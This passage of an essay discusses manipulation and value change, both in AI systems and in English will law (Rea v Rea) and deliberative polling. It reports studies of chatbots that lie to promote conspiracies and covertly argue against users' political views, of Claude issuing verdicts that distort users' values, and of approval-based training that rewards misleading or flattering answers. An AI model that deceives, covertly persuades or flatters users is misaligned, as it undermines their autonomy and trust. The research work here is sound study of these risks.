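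This doesn't work for what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call genuine value change. If Ines drifts from caring about usefulness to caring about beauty, or decides to live differently, her new preferences may be no better informed than her old ones, so more information won't show which the system should serve. Pettigrew would weigh the values of her past, present and future selves, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such methods ignore what makes her a single person.

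They suggest judging an AI assistant by the standards of its role instead, much as people judge a solicitor by both how she treats her clients and whether they leave happy. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that what she wants in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It leaves room for her values to change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, but doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people's values.

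This is better than asking Ines at the end of the month whether she is pleased, because her pleasure no longer decides whether the app treated her well. But it still requires a way to tell manipulation from acceptable influence, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit is not obvious. Developers would also have to teach the standards to AI systems, and one method they suggest is to train the systems on people's judgements of good assistance. If years of flattering chatbots had taught those people to expect flattery, the systems would again be learning from judgements that AI had helped to shape, this time about the standards themselves.

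### Asking for values that are harder to push

A system might avoid some of these problems by learning from better judgements. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a chatbot that asks people what they paid attention to when they made choices that mattered to them, and turns their answers into a "values card". Someone who begins with a slogan about abortion might end up with a card about helping a frightened person to find advice from somebody wiser. A single speech can give someone a slogan, but Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the values on these cards are harder to manipulate, because people learn what to pay attention to only by living according to a value.

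Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 people chosen to represent the American population by age, sex and politics. They used a language model to grade how ideological each person's opening answer was. A survey then asked participants whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Most said yes, and those whose opening answers were ideological were no less likely to say so. The researchers count this as some evidence that the method resists outside influence.

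The result is weak evidence of that, because nobody tried to influence the participants. It shows that people who start with slogans can accept a more personal description of their values. But people in the Swedish park also accepted and defended opinions that an experimenter had reversed. A proper test would expose half the participants to a persuasive campaign before the interview and see whether their cards differed from everyone else's. Even a card that the campaign didn't change might record an older influence. Ines, for example, could describe many choices in which she considered what visitors would think of her house, but the advertisements had shaped all of those choices.

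The interview can influence people too. After making their cards, participants read stories about people who moved from one value to another and judged whether those people had become wiser. A language model wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports two small studies with 30 participants in total. In one, people judged whether a simulated farm worker was behaving respectfully, and in the other they decided moral dilemmas for a driverless car. A language model guessed which features each person was relying on, suggested others to consider, and asked whether they mattered. It then predicted the person's judgements of new cases 9 to 12 per cent more accurately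 than a version that skipped this discussion. But participants judged the new cases only after the discussion, so the model may have learned what they already valued, or it may have been predicting judgements that its suggestions had helped to form. Asking people to judge some of the cases before the discussion would help to separate these explanations.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls for richer descriptions of values that would distinguish changes people endorse on reflection from drift under outside pressure. The paper describes this approach as still mostly theoretical.

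### How far AI systems move people

How much the feedback loop matters depends on how far AI systems can move people's judgements, and in conversation they can move them a long way. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI was also nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. Its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, because coached experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and length.

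*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reserves the word "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. But nobody can check dozens of claims in the middle of a conversation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 3,996 Americans were asked to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. Chatbots that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it.

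People rated the chatbots that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than those that debunked them, and afterwards reported more trust in AI. A company that trained its chatbot on those ratings would reward it for misleading people, much as in Bob's case. More encouragingly, later corrections reversed the effect, and telling the chatbot to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

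Influence that people don't notice seems to be much weaker than open persuasion, at least over a few weeks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, then randomly gave some of them a version that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income. It did this for eight weeks, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion, and moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, some people who had used the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, the covert campaign would move someone in the middle past about 1 per cent of other people, and the open conversation would move them past about 14 per cent.

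This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily change people's politics without their noticing. But basic income may seldom have come up naturally, so people may have heard few of the arguments. The open conversation took place during the final survey, and some of its effect may have faded later. The researchers also compared the covert chatbot with the ordinary one, so the result would not show any influence the two had in common. The study of television advertising has the same limit. Finally, the researchers told the chatbot what to argue, whereas a system that learns from responses could try many approaches and keep whichever worked.

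Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large persuasive effects found in experiments have not carried over to the real world, where there is no evidence of AI persuasion on that scale. This may be because people outside experiments don't go to chatbots to hear arguments about policy. They do, however, ask chatbots for advice about their own lives.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't authentically their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. For example, a user might ask Claude to judge her partner, and Claude might declare him "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what she wanted from the relationship. Other users asked Claude to write every message to someone they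 were courting, and apparently sent the messages word for word.

Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they were more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what someone valued beforehand or did next. Someone who asks for a moral verdict may reject it. So the study doesn't show how many people's values Claude changed.

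Research by Sharma and colleagues shows a problem with learning from approval. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that the researchers rated as having moderate or severe potential for distortion. The researchers also tested a preference model, which is software that developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave higher scores to answers with more potential for distortion. People may like to defer, which isn't always bad for them. But some users who had sent messages that Claude wrote came back and said "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition. A system that learned only from ratings people gave before they sent the messages would have no data on that regret.

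## How can a doubtful judgement be checked from outside?

An observer who doubts a judgement can look for evidence beyond what the person thinks of it now, because people may not notice an influence until later. Some people who sent messages that Claude had written, for example, realised only afterwards that the words didn't sound like them. The observer can consult records from before the influence, ask the person again after time away from it, or compare them with similar people who weren't exposed to it. The observer can also look for judgements the person made against the pressure, or tell them how they came by their view and see how they respond. Each of these checks depends on assumptions that may be false.

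### Other times and other people

Suppose Ines wrote a letter at thirty, before she joined the property developer, asking for her savings to go to her old school. The firm can't have influenced the letter, so it is good evidence of what she valued then. But an observer who uses it to correct what she says at forty assumes that the firm changed her mind, when an illness or a good argument might have done so. The letter may also have been influenced by something else, such as a moving school reunion the week before. No earlier record can show how the advertisements changed her view of success, because they reached her at nine, before she had one.

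Asking Ines again after a year away from the firm assumes that the firm's influence would fade faster than her real values, which may not be true. She would also spend that year among other people, who would influence her too.

Comparing Ines with people who never saw the advertisements assumes that they are otherwise like her. Even if they are, the observer learns more about the group than about Ines. Suppose 60 per cent of people who grew up with the advertisements value visible wealth, compared with 20 per cent of similar people who didn't. If the advertisements never put anybody off wealth, 20 of every 60 people who saw them and hold the view would have held it anyway, and the other 40 hold it because of the advertisements. Unless the observer knows more about Ines, the chance that she is one of the 40 is two thirds.

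A judgement made against pressure is strong evidence of a person's values only if the observer is right about the direction of the pressure. Ines praises big houses at dinner with friends who despise showing off. If she enjoys annoying them, or wants a job from another guest who builds houses, her remark shows much less about her values.

Finally, the observer could tell Ines what the advertisements did and see whether she keeps her view. He would be assuming that his account is true, and that she would judge it by standards the advertisements hadn't shaped. Beth might thank the dean on hearing about the brainwashers, because they may also have shaped the standards she judges by. Somebody else might drop a sound view out of anger at whoever manipulated her into it.

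### Led but not driven

Courts face these problems when a family disputes a will, because by then nobody can ask the testator, the person who made it. The Court of Appeal's *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024) sets out the law of England and Wales, which still relies on a judge's statement to a jury in the 1860s that a testator "may be led but not driven". Relatives may press appeals to her affection, gratitude or pity, but they may not use pressure that overpowers her will "without convincing the judgment".

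A person can be driven without force or threats. A dying man may sign whatever his son puts in front of him just to end the nagging, although it would hardly have moved him a year earlier. Another Victorian judge said that a coerced testator would say, if he could, "this is not my wish, but I must do it".

The test roughly separates people who misreport their values from people whose values have changed. If a daughter spends ten years persuading her mother that her brothers are worthless, and the mother comes to believe it, a will that leaves the brothers nothing states what the mother wants. The court will uphold it, however unfair the daughter was, unless the daughter knew that what she said was false or didn't care whether it was true. Lawyers call that exception fraudulent calumny. The test would be harder to apply to Beth, because if she left all her money to the philosophy department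 the morning after the brainwashing, she would say that this was her wish.

### Anna Rea's will

In 1986 Anna Rea made a will that divided everything equally among her four children. After she had a heart attack in 2009, her daughter Rita moved in and became her main carer. Two of her three sons helped for a while in 2015 but stopped that November. Within days, Anna told a solicitor that she wanted Rita to have her house, her only substantial asset. She died the next summer, aged 85, and her sons learned about the new will only after her death.

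In 2023 a judge decided that Rita had coerced her mother. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in 2024. The courts mostly agreed about what had happened but drew different conclusions from it.

Anna's 1986 will recorded her wishes before the alleged influence. The trial judge thought it suspicious that she had suddenly abandoned it after nearly thirty years. The Court of Appeal answered that a will that old needed reviewing, and that Rita's six years of care gave Anna a reason to change it. This seems right, since a document from 1986 can't show what Anna thought of her children's behaviour in 2015.

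Anna also repeated her wishes when Rita wasn't there. She told her doctor several times that the house should go to Rita. At a second meeting with the solicitor, again without Rita, she changed the draft so that all four children would share the rest of her estate. The Court of Appeal gave these occasions a lot of weight. But they were very short breaks from Rita's influence, because Anna went home to her afterwards and depended on her for care.

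Rita attended the first meeting because Anna insisted, and suggested gifts to the grandchildren and to a friend, Paula Batson. Anna refused. The Court of Appeal took this as a sign that she could stand up to her daughter. The trial judge had pointed out that none of the suggestions affected the house. Anna's refusals show that she wasn't afraid to contradict Rita, but they would be better evidence if she had refused something Rita badly wanted.

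The doctor asked Anna directly whether anyone was putting pressure on her, and she said no. The trial judge complained that this left her to "self-certify". This was a fair complaint, because a frightened woman who had to go home to Rita would probably have said no too. Batson, who lived with both women, gave more useful evidence. She said that Anna was strong-minded and "not a push-over", and that Rita had never abused her.

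The court had no group of similar mothers to compare with Anna, so the nearest substitute was to ask whether a mother in her position might plausibly have made this will of her own accord. The Court of Appeal thought she might have, because Anna believed that her sons had abandoned her and had homes of their own, while Rita had nowhere else to live.

### Who has to prove it

Anyone who alleges undue influence over a will has to prove that it more likely than not occurred. It isn't enough to show that a relative had the power to coerce the testator, or that the circumstances fit coercion. If persuasion is just as likely as coercion, the will stands. The Court of Appeal added that judges may often start by regarding coercion as improbable, because relatives are more likely to rely on affection, gratitude or persuasion.

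That starting point matters a great deal when the evidence is circumstantial. The trial judge listed eight suspicious factors, including Anna's frailty, Rita's forceful personality, the timing of the will and both women's secrecy about it. He also found that Rita had lied about how the will was made. The Court of Appeal found that each factor fitted persuasion too. Rita might have lied to hide that she had encouraged her mother, for example. Factors that are equally likely under coercion and persuasion can't show which took place, however many there are.

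Some of the factors probably pointed slightly towards coercion. Suppose a court starts with a 10 per cent chance of coercion, and each of the eight factors is 1.3 times as likely if there was coercion as if there wasn't. If the factors were independent, together they would raise the chance to about 48 per cent, just short of what the law requires. But they weren't independent, since Anna's frailty explains both why she depended on Rita and why Rita made the appointment. The solicitor, the doctor and Batson also gave evidence against coercion. The Court of Appeal's decision therefore seems reasonable, although it doesn't show that Anna was free from pressure.

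Courts sometimes find coercion. The Gazette's *Wills and undue influence* describes a case in which Ceri Jones denied helping to prepare her mother's will, despite evidence that she had. No lawyer or doctor was involved when her mother signed it, and Ceri continued to distance her mother from family, friends, social workers and the police. Isolating a person this way also removes most outside checks on what that person says, so a court can reasonably treat the isolation itself as evidence of coercion.

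The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) argues that undue influence has become too hard to prove. It happens in private, usually through someone close to the testator, and the testator is dead by the time of the trial. The Commission recommends letting courts infer undue influence from evidence that gives reasonable grounds to suspect it. The judge would have to consider any relationship of influence, what the suspected person did about the will, and the circumstances in which the testator made it. Whoever wanted to uphold the will would then have to show that there was probably no undue influence. The Commission left the government to decide whether to change the law.

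Under this rule, the person who knows most about what happened would have to explain it. Rita, whom the trial judge didn't believe, might have found that difficult, though the other witnesses could still have saved the will. The present rule probably lets some coerced wills stand. The new one would catch more of them, but would also put more genuine gifts to carers at risk, because carers nearly always have a relationship of influence with the people they look after, and testators often have good reason to reward them. Sloan (2025), in *Borkowski's Law of Succession*, notes that under the draft bill a court "may" find undue influence, which gives judges some flexibility but makes the law less certain.

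### Independent advice

A good solicitor can carry out several checks at once by seeing the client alone, asking why she wants the change and keeping notes. But advice helps only if it deals with the influence. In *Naidoo v Barton* (2023), which Sloan also describes, a married couple agreed to make wills that the survivor could not freely change, under which one of their sons would eventually inherit everything. That son ran their business and had suggested the agreement. Judges treat such an agreement as a contract between living people, where they presume undue influence if one person trusts and depends on another and the transaction calls for an explanation. The couple had received advice, but the judge found that it had not ensured they were acting of their own free will, and set the agreement aside.

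Even a client who speaks freely may be mistaken about the facts. Anna told her doctor that her daughter Rita had nothing, but Rita owned a flat, which she sold a few months later, keeping about £186,000. Anna's solicitor didn't know about the flat, and Anna may not have known that Rita still had it. The Court of Appeal answered that such a mistake would make Anna more likely to leave Rita the house without coercion. That is a good reply to the allegation of coercion. But although the will is good evidence of what Anna wanted that day, it is weaker evidence of what she would have wanted if somebody had told her about the flat.

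### A weekend in Dallas

A deliberative poll tries to give a sample of the public the facts and arguments they lack. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on "America in One Room", which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Researchers chose them by stratified random sampling and asked them to rate 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The participants read briefings vetted by experts with opposing views, discussed them in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts. They then rated the proposals again in confidence. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at about the same times but stayed at home.

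Democrats and Republicans were sharply divided over 26 of the proposals. On each, at least 15 per cent of each party had taken the most extreme position on opposite sides, and most of those with an opinion leaned the same way as their party's extremists. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. The table shows four of them.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
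|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the country illegally as children | 8.7 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Require zero-emission cars, lorries and buses | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. The control group hardly changed, so events in the news can't explain shifts like this. Fishkin and colleagues think that partisans had formed their opinions from one-sided arguments and changed them when they seriously considered the other side. If so, the weekend removed the influence of hearing only one side.

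The figures for refugees don't fit that explanation perfectly. Both parties became more willing to admit refugees, and the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further. If each party had simply been missing the other's arguments, one might expect them to have moved towards each other. Perhaps the arguments for admitting refugees are stronger on balance, or perhaps something about the weekend swayed participants in that direction. A general bias towards the left seems unlikely, because average support for the Green New Deal and for zero-emission vehicles fell in both parties.

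Discussion itself could also have influenced people's judgements. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all, so talking to other people seems to matter. *Deliberative Distortions?* warns that the social side of discussion can make a group converge on one attitude or become more extreme, whatever the merits of the arguments. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein blames such shifts on one-sided arguments within the group and on people's wish to keep up with those around them. The Dallas organisers guarded against both problems with balanced briefings, neutral moderators and confidential answers, and never asked for a show of hands. But even someone answering confidentially may be swayed by fondness for the people at her table. Because the organisers assigned people to groups at random, researchers could check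 for such influence by comparing the groups. If the groups' final opinions differed by more than chance would explain, members had probably influenced one another.

The changes in attitude apparently didn't last. PolicyEd, an educational site from the Hoover Institution, says that people "ultimately went back to their old views", although a survey about a year later found that participants still differed from the control group in how they voted. Time away from the weekend's influence may have undone a distortion and revealed their real values, but their old influences could equally have changed their minds back, because they went home from Dallas to the same partisan news and the same friends.

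### Asking the public

Deliberative polls are meant to show what people would think after hearing the arguments. A philosopher might instead use people's judgements to correct the ones she relies on in reflective equilibrium. In *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, Baderin (2017) argues that the philosopher should take her judgements about particular cases from the public, but supply the principles and reconcile the two herself.

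The main reason is that philosophers' theories influence their judgements about cases. Rawls excluded judgements that people reach by consciously applying a principle, but Baderin points out that someone who has absorbed a principle may apply it without noticing. Philosophers also know which verdict would suit which theory, and may have built a career on one of those theories. Baderin borrows a comparison with scientists who give their observations to independent coders who don't know what result the experimenters hope for.

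One experiment she cites suggests that the public can play this role. People rejected the general principle that anyone deserves extra rewards for talents they were lucky to be born with. But when they read about particular people who performed better because of natural talent, they tended to say that those people deserved more. Baderin finds this apparent inconsistency encouraging, because it suggests that people weren't working out their verdicts from a principle. It would be a problem for anyone who wanted to take principles, as well as verdicts, from the public.

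Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit go further with what they call public reflective equilibrium. They interviewed people about disadvantage, and wanted the public to also contribute principles and help with the reasoning. Baderin objects that most people don't organise their opinions into principles, and that it isn't clear how a crowd could reconcile so many conflicting views. She notes that Wolff and de-Shalit made most of their theoretical decisions beforehand, and that the interviews led them to add only one item to their list of important capabilities.

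In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, the order of the cases swayed philosophers about as much as it swayed other academics. This weakens the reply that philosophers have at least thought carefully about the cases. Baderin adds that researchers who survey the public can control the conditions in which people judge, and look for patterns that no individual could see in herself. If opinions about inheritance tax vary with social class, for instance, self-interest may be affecting the answers.

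When the public disagrees, Baderin would start from the majority's judgement and give it less weight the more disagreement there is. She thinks widely shared views are less likely to come from one narrow perspective. This is plausible if people's experiences differ in relevant ways, but a whole public can share one influence. If everyone in Ines's country grew up with the same advertisements, their agreement that her cousin has succeeded would add very little to her own opinion. Looking for patterns across classes wouldn't reveal the influence either if it affected every class equally.

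A philosopher's theory may be an advantage. In a country where nearly everyone accepts slavery, someone who judges each case by a principle of equal worth will judge more cases correctly than her neighbours. Her judgements can't independently confirm the principle, but they can give her neighbours a reason to reconsider their own.

Baderin's method would therefore work better for Ines if the public included people from elsewhere. A researcher could ask people who grew up in countries with little advertising, or read what people wrote about success before television. These people would have had influences of their own, such as a church or a landlord. But if they also admired people like the cousin, advertisements couldn't be the reason they did.
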